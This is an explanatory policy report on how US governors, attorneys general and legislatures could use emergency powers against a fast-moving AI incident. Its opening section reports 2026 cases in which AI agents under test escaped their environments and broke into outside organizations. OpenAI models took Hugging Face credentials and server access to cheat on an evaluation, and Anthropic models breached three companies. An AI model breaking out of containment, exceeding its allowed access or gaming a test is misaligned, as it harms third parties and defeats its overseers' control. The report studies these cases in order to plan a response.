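# What US state emergency powers could do during a fast-moving AI incident

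## What a fast-moving AI incident is, and who in a state could respond

Every US state gives its governor extra legal powers for disasters. Governors use them to evacuate coastlines before hurricanes and to send the National Guard into flooded towns, and in 2020 they used them to close nonessential businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. *State Emergency Authorities to Address COVID-19* (Della Rocca, Fry and colleagues, 2020) surveyed these laws as the virus spread, including California's statute, which listed cyberterrorism and sudden energy shortages alongside fire, flood and epidemic as grounds for a state of emergency. Before 2026, governors had little reason to ask whether these powers would help against an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

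An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or people using one, causes or threatens serious harm. A fast-moving one does so over hours or days. This excludes much of what worries state officials about AI, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user over several months. Legislatures and courts have time to deal with those harms.

### Three kinds of incident

In the first kind of incident, people use AI to carry out a large cyberattack. Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long series of steps with little human guidance) to attack a state's hospitals, water utilities and county offices over a weekend. The attackers may be abroad. The company whose model they use may not know about the attack, and may be willing to cut them off once someone tells it.

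The second kind of incident, loss of control, has no human attacker. An AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, and the operator cannot promptly stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit policy institute RAND, defines the term more broadly, as any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The narrower definition suits emergency law better, because a governor deciding whether to step in needs to know whether the operator can end the incident alone.

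In the third kind, an AI failure disables power, hospitals or another essential service without an attack or an escape. A utility's AI control system might miscalculate demand and black out a region, or a hospital chain might lose the AI system that handles its drug orders. Switching the system off may make things worse if staff no longer have another way to do the work. None of the 2026 events below was of this kind, though Somani and colleagues warn that failures in advanced models could spread across essential services as those services come to rely on AI.

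### The incidents of 2026

The subject came to governors' attention through an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models left the closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

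OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. On July 10 the agents found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. By July 12, a Sunday, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. They took more credentials and a limited amount of private data. From July 13 they also attacked OpenAI's internal networks, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster there. That day an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping the test runs. They linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed the link on July 21. One OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the outage meant.

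Hugging Face had by then dealt with the intrusion on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, expelled the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It concluded from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation. The company did not know whose system it was, but thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or a freely downloadable one.

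For a state, that gap matters more than the damage. For several days Hugging Face knew that an AI system was attacking it but not who operated the system, and the operator did not know that its system was attacking anyone. To Hugging Face, the loss-of-control incident looked just like a cyberattack by people using AI. During those days, even a governor with unlimited power to order a company to stop would not have known which company to order.

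The disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, before the package registry's automatic defenses removed it after about an hour. In the third, the model broke into a company's application, then stopped by itself when it identified the target as real.

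The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, halted all such tests the same day, and notified the victims on July 27. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic regards the episodes as closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models, since it had told the models that they were working inside a simulation. That distinction matters for blame, and perhaps for how likely a repeat is, but it would have made no difference to an official trying to protect the three organizations, because an operator cannot promptly stop an attack it doesn't know about.

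Governments were also among the victims. In June, OpenAI agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but did not reach individuals' medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI learned of the breach in mid-August and told Medicare on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. The agents also breached two Australian state bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Over the same summer, OpenAI agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website.

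How common such events are depends on what one counts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources said that most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and that some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI nonetheless paused training of its most capable models. California officials give much smaller numbers. The governor's office refers to dozens of incidents, and the attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Somani and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

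California acted first. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules, including a requirement that developers build in a "kill switch". *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order came amid public alarm over the hackings and the prospect of AI bringing down the power grid, and that Newsom had vetoed a bill with similar provisions two years earlier. The resulting proposals, published in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

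### What states may do and what the federal government may do

States can protect their residents without federal permission. They hold the police power, a general authority over health, safety and welfare that has little to do with police officers. It is the legal basis for quarantines, building codes, restaurant inspections and the licensing of doctors. The federal government, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, such as regulating commerce between the states and conducting war. The Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states and the people.

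The listed federal powers cover most of what an AI company does, since a model that serves customers nationwide is part of interstate commerce. When valid federal law and state law conflict, federal law prevails, a rule called preemption. The Constitution also protects companies and individuals from state governments, even in an emergency, and a governor cannot send inspectors into a building in another state.

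Emergency statutes give one person much of a state's police power. Della Rocca and colleagues explain that a California governor who proclaims a state of emergency may exercise "all police power vested in the state" within the affected area and has complete authority over state agencies.

### Who acts for a state

The governor is the official with the widest authority and the only one who can direct most of the others. The governor issues the emergency declaration, which formally activates emergency powers, and the binding orders that follow from it.

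A state's emergency management agency coordinates the response. It keeps the state's disaster plans, runs the operations center, and moves people and supplies to where local officials need them. California's agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), already has a role in AI policy. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, report critical safety incidents under state law. All 50 states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which lets states send each other staff and equipment, so a small state without AI specialists could in principle borrow some from another state.

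A state's utility commission oversees electricity by regulating the prices and service of privately owned power companies. In most states the governor appoints its members, but they decide cases independently. The commission does not operate the grid, and in many states it has little authority over utilities owned by a city or a customer cooperative.

The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, so the attorney general may be a political opponent of the governor and need not wait for the governor to act. The attorney general can subpoena documents and sue, as California's Rob Bonta did in November when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted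 messages. An attorney general usually needs a court order to make a company stop something immediately.

Each governor commands the state's National Guard, a part-time military force, unless the president calls it into federal service. The Guard has many trained people, and some units specialize in defending computer networks. It could secure a site or help a hospital rebuild its systems.

City and county officials are likely to arrive first. They control the local police, the fire department and the building inspectors, and they can declare local emergencies. These declarations may not last long. In Colorado, a local emergency lapses after seven days unless the governing board extends it.

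### Where a state could intervene

These officials could act on an AI incident at five places.

| Place | What a state would try to do there | Who would lead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Order the developer or operator to stop running the model | Governor | Officials may not know which company it is, or it may be in another state |
| The building | Enter, close or take over a data center | Governor, with local officials | Other data centers keep running the same model |
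| The electricity | Have the utility disconnect the data center | Governor or utility commission | Data centers have backup generators |
| The network | Have carriers cut the data center's connections | Governor | Federal law governs much of communications |
| The courts | Obtain a judge's order against the company | Attorney general | The state needs evidence quickly |

A large developer's AI model is hard to tie to one building because copies of it run in several states at once, often on machines rented from a cloud company. A trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights. The operator copies this file onto compute, the specialized computers that run AI models, inside a data center. When someone in Ohio types a question, routing software sends it to whichever site has room, so one answer might come from Iowa and the next from Virginia. If one site goes offline, the software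 sends its traffic to the others. Agents complicate this further, because the model may run in one state while the commands it issues run on another company's computers somewhere else.

A state that closes a data center within its borders therefore reduces the operator's capacity but may well leave the model running. The operator's own engineers are best placed to withdraw it everywhere. That worked in July, though late. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI had never meant to release, and the company could stop the test runs and quarantine the weights itself.

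Developers cannot shut off open-weight models in the same way, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyze the attack after the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work. If the attacker had been using an open-weight model, as the company at first thought possible, no developer could have turned it off.

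## How a governor declares an emergency, and what the declaration allows

A governor who wants to use emergency powers against an AI incident must first sign an emergency declaration. The governor doesn't need a vote, a hearing or anyone else's approval, and the governor's lawyers can probably draft the document in an hour or two. The law limits what counts as an emergency, what the governor may then order, and how long the powers last.

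### From trigger to order

The governor must first find that events meet the statute's definition of an emergency or disaster. California also requires that either a local official ask for the proclamation or the governor find that local authorities cannot cope. If attackers hit a dozen county hospitals, local officials would quickly ask for one. A loss-of-control incident may have no obvious local victim, in which case the governor would have to rely on the state's own evidence.

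The declaration is short. The *Texas Disaster Act of 1975* (chapter 418 of the state's Government Code) requires it to describe the nature of the disaster, the threatened area and the conditions that caused it. The area can be hard to define in an AI incident. An attack on water utilities threatens a specific area, but a model running in several states at once does not, so a governor would probably name the whole state, as governors did in 2020.

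The declaration mostly changes what the government itself may do. It activates the state's emergency plan, frees money and puts agencies under the governor's direct command. Governors often want little more than that. In September 2026 Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, declared a state of emergency over a shortage of hay. According to Newsroom America, a site that republishes official announcements, the declaration allowed wider truckloads, opened emergency funds and activated protections against price gouging. Only the price rules compelled anyone to do anything.

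Governors can compel people through emergency orders, which in Texas "have the force and effect of law". The Texas governor may control who enters a disaster area and who occupies premises there, and may commandeer private property, with compensation. The Texas act also gives the governor power over sales, but only of alcohol, explosives and combustibles. Virginia's governor has broader power over the use and sale of goods, services and resources under emergency programs, which a lawyer could more easily stretch to cover an AI service.

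Most governors can also suspend laws in a disaster. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) cites a survey that found 42 can suspend statutes or regulations, and 35 of those can suspend statutes. In an AI incident, this would let a state hire a security firm without competitive bidding, or let nurses with out-of-state licenses work in hospitals that had gone back to paper charts. Suspending a law removes legal obstacles for people who want to help, but it does much less against an unwilling company, because the state would need to impose a duty rather than remove one.

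Disobeying an emergency order is usually a misdemeanor. In California the maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The fine is too small to deter a large AI developer, though the jail term might deter its executives. A state facing open defiance would more likely seek a court order than prosecute, since judges can impose escalating penalties for contempt.

The emergency ends when the governor or legislature ends it, or when a time limit expires. The emergency orders normally lapse with it.

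### The four statutes side by side

Four states matter most in an AI incident. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic. Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, and Texas is building them quickly. New York has its own law on frontier models.

| | California | Texas | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Emergency Services Act | Government Code, chapter 418 | Executive Law, article 2-B | Code, title 44 |
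| What counts | Disaster or extreme peril to people and property, likely to exceed what any one county or city can handle | Widespread or severe damage, injury or loss from any natural or man-made cause, or an imminent threat of it | Much the same as Texas, where local governments cannot respond adequately | An event or threat that may cause substantial harm to people or property |
| Cyber events | Cyberterrorism | Cybersecurity event | Cyber event | Cyber incident, with a broad definition |
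| Time limit | None | 30 days, renewable by the governor | Six months, renewable by the governor | 45 days for emergency orders |
| Suspending laws | Regulatory and procedural statutes, and agency rules | Statutes on the procedures of state business, and agency rules | Any state or local law, for 30 days at a time | No general power over statutes |
| Penalty | Up to six months in jail and $1,000 | Up to 180 days in jail or $1,000, if the emergency plan provides for it | A misdemeanor for violating local emergency orders; no general penalty for violating the governor's | Up to 12 months in jail and $2,500, if the order provides for it |
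| Legislature's check | Resolution of both houses, without the governor's signature | A new law, which the governor can veto | Resolution of both houses, without the governor's signature | Orders lapse unless the legislature acts |

California's governor has the strongest position because an emergency declaration gives the governor the state's whole police power and does not expire automatically. Governor Newsom's COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to February 2023. The legislature could have ended it at any time by a simple majority vote in each house but did not.

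In Texas, a declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can renew it as often as he likes. Governor Greg Abbott renewed his COVID-19 declaration every month for more than three years. The text in Counsel Stack's *Declaration of State of Disaster* (2026) still has the 30-day limit and lets the legislature end a disaster only "by law", which means passing a bill that the governor may veto. The legislature's regular session runs for about five months in odd-numbered years, and only the governor can call members back at other times. The sponsor of a 2025 reform bill complained, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, that when a disaster strikes between sessions, legislators can act only as far as the governor permits.

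In March 2020 the New York legislature gave Governor Andrew Cuomo authority to issue any directive necessary to cope with a disaster, and a year later it took that authority back. The state's act still lets the governor suspend laws and direct state agencies, but a governor who ordered a private company to stop running an AI model would need another legal basis or would have to argue that the order was a condition attached to a suspension. Mayors and county executives have a clearer power over private premises, since in a local emergency they may prohibit or regulate the use of buildings within a zone they designate. The mayor of Buffalo, for example, might have a better claim than the governor to authority over a data center in the city.

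Virginia limits its governor's emergency powers mainly by time. Emergency orders last 45 days, and if the General Assembly takes no action by then, the governor may not issue the same or a similar order for the same emergency. That is ample time to deal with an incident that lasts a weekend, but the limit could cause trouble if a copy of the same model resurfaced in the third month and lawyers disagreed over whether that was a new emergency.

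### Would an AI incident qualify?

None of the four statutes mentions artificial intelligence, but all of them cover computer attacks. *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents in Emergency and Disaster Statutes* (Greenberg, 2022), a compilation on file with Vermont's legislature, lists California, Texas and Virginia among the states whose statutes do so. California added "cyberterrorism" in 2018 through *Senate Bill No. 532* (LegiScan, 2018). A large AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals and utilities would meet any of the definitions. Lawyers in California might argue over whether a gang that only wants money commits "cyberterrorism", but this would not matter much, because the definition that FindLaw reproduces also covers "other conditions" of similar gravity, except labor disputes and wartime attack. Courts have read that phrase broadly. In 2008 a state appeals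 court upheld Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's use of it to declare an emergency over crowded prisons.

A loss-of-control incident is harder to fit into these definitions, because no person intends the harm and "terrorism" is plainly the wrong word. California's governor would have to rely on the catch-all phrase. Texas and New York accept any natural or man-made cause, with or without an attacker. Virginia's definition fits best because it doesn't depend on who or what caused the event. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardizes computers, the information on them, or the physical systems they control.

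Severity would be harder to establish. Texas requires damage that is "widespread or severe", or an imminent threat of it, and California requires extreme peril to both people and property. Based on what was known on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, the attack would have been hard to call a disaster under either statute. To justify a declaration, a governor might have cited what the unidentified system could do next, but would have had little evidence about that.

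An AI failure can disable an essential service without anyone breaking into a system, so it may not count as a cyber event. State emergency definitions cover such failures unevenly. Virginia lists power failures and industrial accidents. California lists a "sudden and severe energy shortage", but a shortage involving regulated utilities qualifies only if it requires measures beyond the utility commission's authority. Texas defines an "energy emergency" as a shortage of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuel, which excludes electricity. For an AI-caused blackout in Houston, the governor would instead rely on the general words about man-made causes, which are broad enough to cover it.

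A smaller version of this incident could fall outside the California act. If one hospital chain loses its drug-ordering system, and each affected county can manage with its own staff, conditions do not exceed local control and the governor has no grounds to declare a state emergency. That is probably the right result, because the chain needs pharmacists and a backup system, which other hospitals and the state health department can supply without a proclamation.

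In a serious incident, the definitions of an emergency are unlikely to stop a governor from declaring one. Evidence is the bigger problem, because in the first hours the operator will have the proof that a model is out of control, or that software and not a fallen power line caused an outage.

### Declaring before the harm

By the time a governor has that proof, the damage may be done. Newsom declared an emergency on September 21, 2026, before any storms had arrived, because the coming El Niño might be the strongest on record. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific that can bring heavy winter storms to California. The measures include flood supplies, National Guard support, public alerts and faster permits, according to the summary on Newsroom America.

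All four statutes allow some form of declaration before harm occurs. Texas and New York cover imminent threats, and Virginia covers the threat of an emergency as well as its occurrence. California requires that conditions of peril already exist, but peril can exist before any injury occurs, and the statute expressly includes the governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction. By the same reasoning, a credible warning about a dangerous AI system would probably be enough in some cases.

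An AI emergency differs from El Niño in two ways. Forecasters publish measurements that anyone can check, while the evidence that a model is dangerous usually consists of a developer's private test results. The second difference is who is harmed by a mistake. Newsom used the proclamation to move the state's own people and supplies, so if the winter turns out dry, California will have lost some money and effort. But ordering a company to shut down a model that would have done no harm hurts the company and everyone who relied on the model, possibly including hospitals.

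*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) argues against declaring an emergency early. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in October, warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk threatens to normalize the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency occurs. Spanberger's hay shortage declaration gives the worry some support, because it suggests how ordinary declarations have already become. Many experts also expect more capable models to be more dangerous, so a governor who treated that expectation as an imminent threat could keep an emergency going indefinitely.

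A strict rule against early declarations could delay a governor too long, because in a fast-moving incident the useful moment may come before visible harm. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that a model has copied its weights to servers the company cannot identify. If the governor waits until someone is hurt, the copies may have spread too far for any order to matter. The developer's report should be enough under all four statutes, because it concerns a specific event and a specific system rather than a general fear of next year's models.

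The statutes do not draw this line, so governors would have to. One sensible approach would be to declare early for the kind of work Newsom did in September: bringing in specialists, warning hospitals and utilities, and checking that they can run without the system in question. An order against a company should require evidence about that company's system. Texas already has a milder option, the limited purpose declaration, which only lets the governor suspend certain rules and deadlines.

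### How legislatures cut the powers after 2020

Governors used these powers with little interference from legislatures until the pandemic, when all 50 declared emergencies over the same event for the first time. Legislators grew impatient as the emergencies lasted for months. Schwab counts more than 750 bills to limit governors' emergency powers in the 2020 and 2021 sessions, and 15 states that enacted such limits. He adds Michigan, where the state supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency statute 4–3 in a case that the legislature's Republican majority welcomed. Together the 16 states hold about 43 percent of the US population.

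The figure is probably low, because Schwab's own notes describe new limits in Arizona, Virginia and Wyoming that are missing from his list of 15. In the other direction, he counts Texas as a state where only the legislature may now restrict business operations, which appears to be wrong. The act's sections on the governor's powers contain no such rule, apart from a ban on restricting firearms businesses and shooting ranges. Texas Policy Research's *SB 871* describes a 2025 bill that would have let only the legislature limit businesses after the first 30 days of a disaster. The bill passed the Senate but died on June 2, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX SB871* (2025).

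Kentucky went furthest in limiting its governor's emergency powers by ordinary legislation. In 2021 its Republican legislature overrode the vetoes of Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, and limited his emergency orders to 30 days unless legislators extended them. The new laws also let the legislature end an emergency at any time and require the governor to get the attorney general's approval to suspend a statute. Beshear sued, and a lower court blocked parts of the laws. In August 2021 the Kentucky Supreme Court let them take effect, reasoning that the governor's emergency powers came mainly from statutes, which the legislature could rewrite.

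In 2020, Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end Governor Tom Wolf's disaster declaration with a resolution it never sent him to sign, and the state supreme court ruled that it could not end it that way. Legislators then put constitutional amendments on the May 2021 primary ballot, and voters approved them by about 52 to 48 percent. A disaster declaration in Pennsylvania now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's agreement, as it soon did with Wolf's.

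Party conflict explains much of the backlash, as Schwab argues, but not in Ohio, where Republican legislators overrode the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine, to set the current 90-day limit.

The case for the cuts is serious. Legislatures wrote most emergency statutes with hurricanes and floods in mind, which everyone agrees are emergencies and which end. They did not expect one official to decide for a year or more which businesses could open. Supporters argue that measures with such wide effects need the approval of elected representatives, and that a time limit ensures someone asks for it. Schwab concedes that much of the legislators' concern was well-founded.

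Schwab thinks the new laws are the wrong remedy. Legislatures are slow by design. Forty states have part-time legislatures, and before the pandemic 14 states allowed only the governor to call a special session. The executive branch has the expert staff and the running briefings. Worst of all, in his view, the new laws let legislators approve or end an emergency but not amend a particular order. He would prefer automatic legislative sessions after a declaration, fuller reporting by governors, and review of individual orders. Schwab was Pennsylvania's general counsel, so he is not a neutral observer, but his point about all-or-nothing votes still holds.

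Most time limits on emergency declarations would barely constrain a governor in a fast-moving AI incident. Eleven days passed between the theft of Hugging Face users' credentials and OpenAI's public acknowledgment that its models were responsible, and Montana's 21-day limit, among the shortest, would have covered that period. Schwab's strongest examples are disasters that outlast the declaration, such as a wildfire still burning when it expires. The AI equivalent would be an open-weight model that attackers kept using for months after the first attack and that no developer could switch off.

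Limits on particular actions would constrain a governor on the first day. Kentucky now prohibits closure orders that go beyond the least restrictive federal guidelines, and no federal guidelines exist for closing an AI company. Idaho forbids its governor to alter any statutory provision. Utah requires the governor to notify the legislature before declaring an emergency. Legislators wrote these rules for restaurants, churches and schools during a pandemic, and a court would have to decide how far they apply to data centers. Kentucky also gives its attorney general a veto over suspending statutes. The attorney general is elected separately, might belong to the other party and might be hard to reach at night.

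Supporters of the cuts can fairly argue that an AI emergency is a poor reason to restore all the emergency powers governors had in 2020. A legislature that wants faster action against AI systems can grant that power separately, with its own trigger and time limit. Such a narrow statute would also be easier to defend, because the Michigan court objected to a governor holding nearly the whole police power indefinitely, with no real standards to guide its use.

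### What a legislature could do itself

Most writing on emergencies concentrates on governors, but Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) argues that legislatures may have emergency authority of their own. Thirty-five state constitutions contain a version of a "continuity of government" clause that the federal government drafted at the height of the Cold War. These clauses let the legislature keep the state running after a catastrophe, typically by filling vacant offices and departing from normal procedures. Frazier wants to revive them partly because of the backlash against governors. Governors' powers are shrinking in many states while AI makes serious disruption more likely, so Frazier thinks someone should find out what legislatures can do.

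Whether an AI incident qualifies depends on the clause's wording. New York's clause covers emergencies caused by enemy attack or by disasters "natural or otherwise", which would include any sufficiently severe AI incident. The Texas clause refers to disasters caused by enemy attack. A foreign government's AI-assisted cyberattack might qualify, but a model that escaped from a Texas data center would not, unless a court read "enemy" very loosely.

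These clauses are also limited to protecting the operations of government, so they would matter most if an AI incident had knocked out the state's own communications or left its officials unable to work. They are a weak basis for ordering a private developer to do anything, and a legislature would struggle to assemble within the hours when it would need to act. Legislatures have rarely invoked them and no court has settled what they permit, which is why Frazier wants states to clarify them by amendment now, before an emergency.

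## Ordering a business to stop: pandemic closures, permit suspensions and court orders

Even after declaring an emergency, a state must still order a company to stop running an AI model, and the order needs a legal basis that will hold up when the company challenges it. States have three established ways to do this, which differ in speed and in what officials must have before they start.

| Method | Who gives the order | How fast it can work | What it requires | Main weakness |
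|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure by emergency order | Governor or health officer | Hours | A statute that covers the activity | Courts may find that the statute does not go that far |
| Permit suspension | The agency that issued the permit | Days, or less if the agency has the evidence | A permit to suspend | Most AI developers do not hold one |
| Court order | A judge, usually at the attorney general's request | A day or so | A known defendant, sworn evidence and a law the defendant is probably breaking | An appeals court can put the order on hold |

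### Closing businesses by emergency order

In March 2020, most governors who closed businesses closed everything and then listed exceptions. California's order exempted the 16 sectors that the federal government treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy, food and health care. New York left the list to its economic development agency and let businesses apply for essential status. Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, used the federal government's industry codes to classify each industry as "life-sustaining" or not.

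These lists of essential businesses protected the computer industry. New York's included data centers, as did the federal guidance that many states borrowed. An AI incident would call for the reverse, an order that names one company or model and leaves almost everyone else alone.

The closures took effect quickly. Newsom announced California's on a Thursday evening, and it applied at once. New York gave businesses about two days. Wolf gave Pennsylvania businesses a few hours, but he postponed enforcement over the following weekend as the state received many requests for waivers, eventually more than 40,000. Deciding which businesses were essential took far longer than writing the order, and a governor who orders a single company to close can skip that step.

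The pandemic orders would also have been a poor fit for an AI company because they closed premises but let work continue remotely. An order to stop a model would have to prohibit running it, wherever the staff were.

Not every emergency statute clearly allows a governor to order a business to stop. Many give the governor power over the movement of people and the "occupancy of premises" in a disaster area. Della Rocca and colleagues found this wording in Colorado's act, and it also appears in Pennsylvania's and Texas's. A governor could use it to empty a building, but a data center can run for some time with nobody inside. Della Rocca and colleagues describe a broader clause in Connecticut, which allows the governor to take any other steps reasonably necessary in light of the emergency. That clause, or California's grant of the whole police power, is a better legal basis for a shutdown order.

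Officials enforced the closures mainly with warnings. For businesses that needed a license, the threat of suspending it was often more effective. New York's liquor authority suspended the licenses of more than 200 bars and restaurants in 2020. A few cases went to court. In Dallas, a judge ordered a salon owner, Shelley Luther, to close, and when she stayed open he sentenced her to a week in jail for contempt. She had violated Governor Greg Abbott's own closure order, but he then rewrote his orders to remove jail as a punishment, and the Texas Supreme Court ordered her release after two days.

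### How courts ruled on the closures

Governors defending their closures relied first on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Cambridge, Massachusetts, had required adults to be vaccinated during a smallpox outbreak, and Henning Jacobson was fined $5 for refusing. The US Supreme Court upheld the fine by 7–2. It reasoned that the police power includes protecting a community against an epidemic, and that individual liberty is subject to reasonable restraint for that purpose. It said judges should step in only if a measure has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights, but also that officials could go too far in a particular case.

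*Jacobson* concerned what a state may do. Most of the 2020 cases that governors lost in state courts depended on the narrower question of whether the legislature had given the official the power to issue the order.

In April 2020, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the governor's pandemic business closures in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, about three weeks after a candidate for the state legislature, a golf course and several other plaintiffs sued. The plaintiffs argued that a pandemic was not a "natural disaster" under the state's emergency code, which listed events such as floods and storms. The court read the list's closing reference to other catastrophes broadly, and it rejected the argument that a business with no infections on site lay outside the disaster area. It also found the closures a reasonable use of the police power. Three of the seven justices dissented in part, because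 they doubted that the waiver process gave businesses a fair hearing.

Two parts of that ruling would help a governor in an AI incident. A court might read "other catastrophes" broadly enough to include a runaway AI system, and a developer's office could be in the disaster area even if all the damage happened elsewhere. But the dissent's objection would be stronger against an order that named one company. Pennsylvania's order applied to whole industries, and the law rarely entitles each member of an industry to its own hearing. A company has a stronger right to be heard when the order is a decision about that company alone.

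If the danger is urgent, a state can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court allowed health inspectors to seize and destroy food they judged rotten without first hearing from the owner, because the owner could sue later and recover its losses if the inspectors were wrong. A state that shuts down an AI model on thin evidence could rely on the same reasoning if it offers the developer a prompt hearing.

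Wisconsin's officials lost in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*. Governor Tony Evers's emergency declaration was due to expire after 60 days, and the legislature was unlikely to extend it. Andrea Palm, who ran the state health department, issued a stay-at-home order in April under her department's own powers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court struck it down 4–3 in May, and bars opened the same night. The court held that an order telling everyone in the state what to do was a "rule", which the department could make only through a formal process that gives legislators a say. It also held that the order went beyond what the health statutes allowed.

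Wisconsin's definition of a rule covers orders of general application, so an order against a single AI developer probably would not count as a rule, but an order to every developer in the state would. Finding the authority to issue either order would be harder, because an agency can use only the powers in its own statutes, and health departments' powers concern disease.

In October 2020, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down the state's 1945 emergency statute. A separate 1976 law required the legislature's approval for any emergency longer than 28 days. When that time ran out, Governor Gretchen Whitmer had ended her declaration and immediately declared the same emergency again, and all seven justices agreed that she could not extend her powers that way. Three days after the ruling, the state's health director reissued many of the restrictions under a public health law on epidemics. A governor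 who lost a case over an AI shutdown order would have no equivalent law to use instead.

In November 2020, the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* to block New York's pandemic limits on religious services. The case concerned the US Constitution, not the governor's authority under state law. In areas with many infections, the state had limited services to 10 or 25 people while letting businesses it considered essential admit any number. Because the limits treated worship worse than comparable activities, the state had to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court found them far stricter than necessary and said that the Constitution still applies in a pandemic.

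An AI company would probably cite the case to argue that shutting down its model restricts its speech or its users' speech. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model produces. A governor can lower the risk by tying the order to what the system did, such as breaking into computers, and by giving the same treatment to any other developer whose system did the same thing. An order that stopped one company but left a similar system running elsewhere would invite the kind of comparison that led New York to lose the case.

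Each of these rulings came at least three weeks after the state imposed the restriction. In a fast-moving AI incident, a shutdown order would have succeeded or failed by then. A company's best chance would be a temporary order blocking the state, which a judge can issue quickly. In April 2020 a federal judge in Kentucky barred Louisville's mayor from stopping a church's drive-in Easter service the day after the church sued. A governor should therefore have the evidence ready for a judge when issuing a shutdown order.

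### When a large company refuses

Tesla's case in California went differently from that of the Dallas salon owner, who went to jail. In March 2020 the health officer of Alameda County ordered most businesses to close. As Della Rocca and colleagues explain, a local health officer in California may take "any preventive measure" needed against a health hazard during an emergency. Tesla kept its Fremont factory running for almost a week after the order took effect, although the county sheriff's office had said publicly that the plant was not essential. Tesla stopped production on March 23.

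In May the state began letting manufacturers reopen but allowed counties to keep stricter rules, and the county told Tesla to wait. On Saturday, May 9, Tesla sued, arguing among other things that the governor's exemption for critical infrastructure overrode the county's order. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to move the company's headquarters out of California. On Monday he announced that Tesla was restarting production against the county's rules and said that if police arrested anyone, it should be only him.

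The police arrested no one. The county told Tesla that it was violating the order and asked for a safety plan. Within about a day, the county accepted the plan with some additions and agreed that the factory could reopen the following week. President Trump had meanwhile publicly called for it to open. Tesla dropped its suit on May 20 and moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021.

Tesla's defiance is weak evidence that a large company can ignore an emergency order. Tesla closed for seven weeks, and by the time it refused to stay closed, the governor had already said that manufacturers elsewhere in the state could open. The county and Tesla were only about a week apart on the reopening date, and Tesla employed some 10,000 people. A state trying to stop an ongoing cyberattack would have much more reason to enforce its order, and more public support.

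The county could also tell whether the factory was operating, because anyone could see cars leaving it. State officials could check whether an AI developer had stopped a public chatbot by trying to use it, but they couldn't see whether the same model was still running inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal tests, so a state would need access to the company's records or engineers to confirm that the company had obeyed.

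### Suspending a permit

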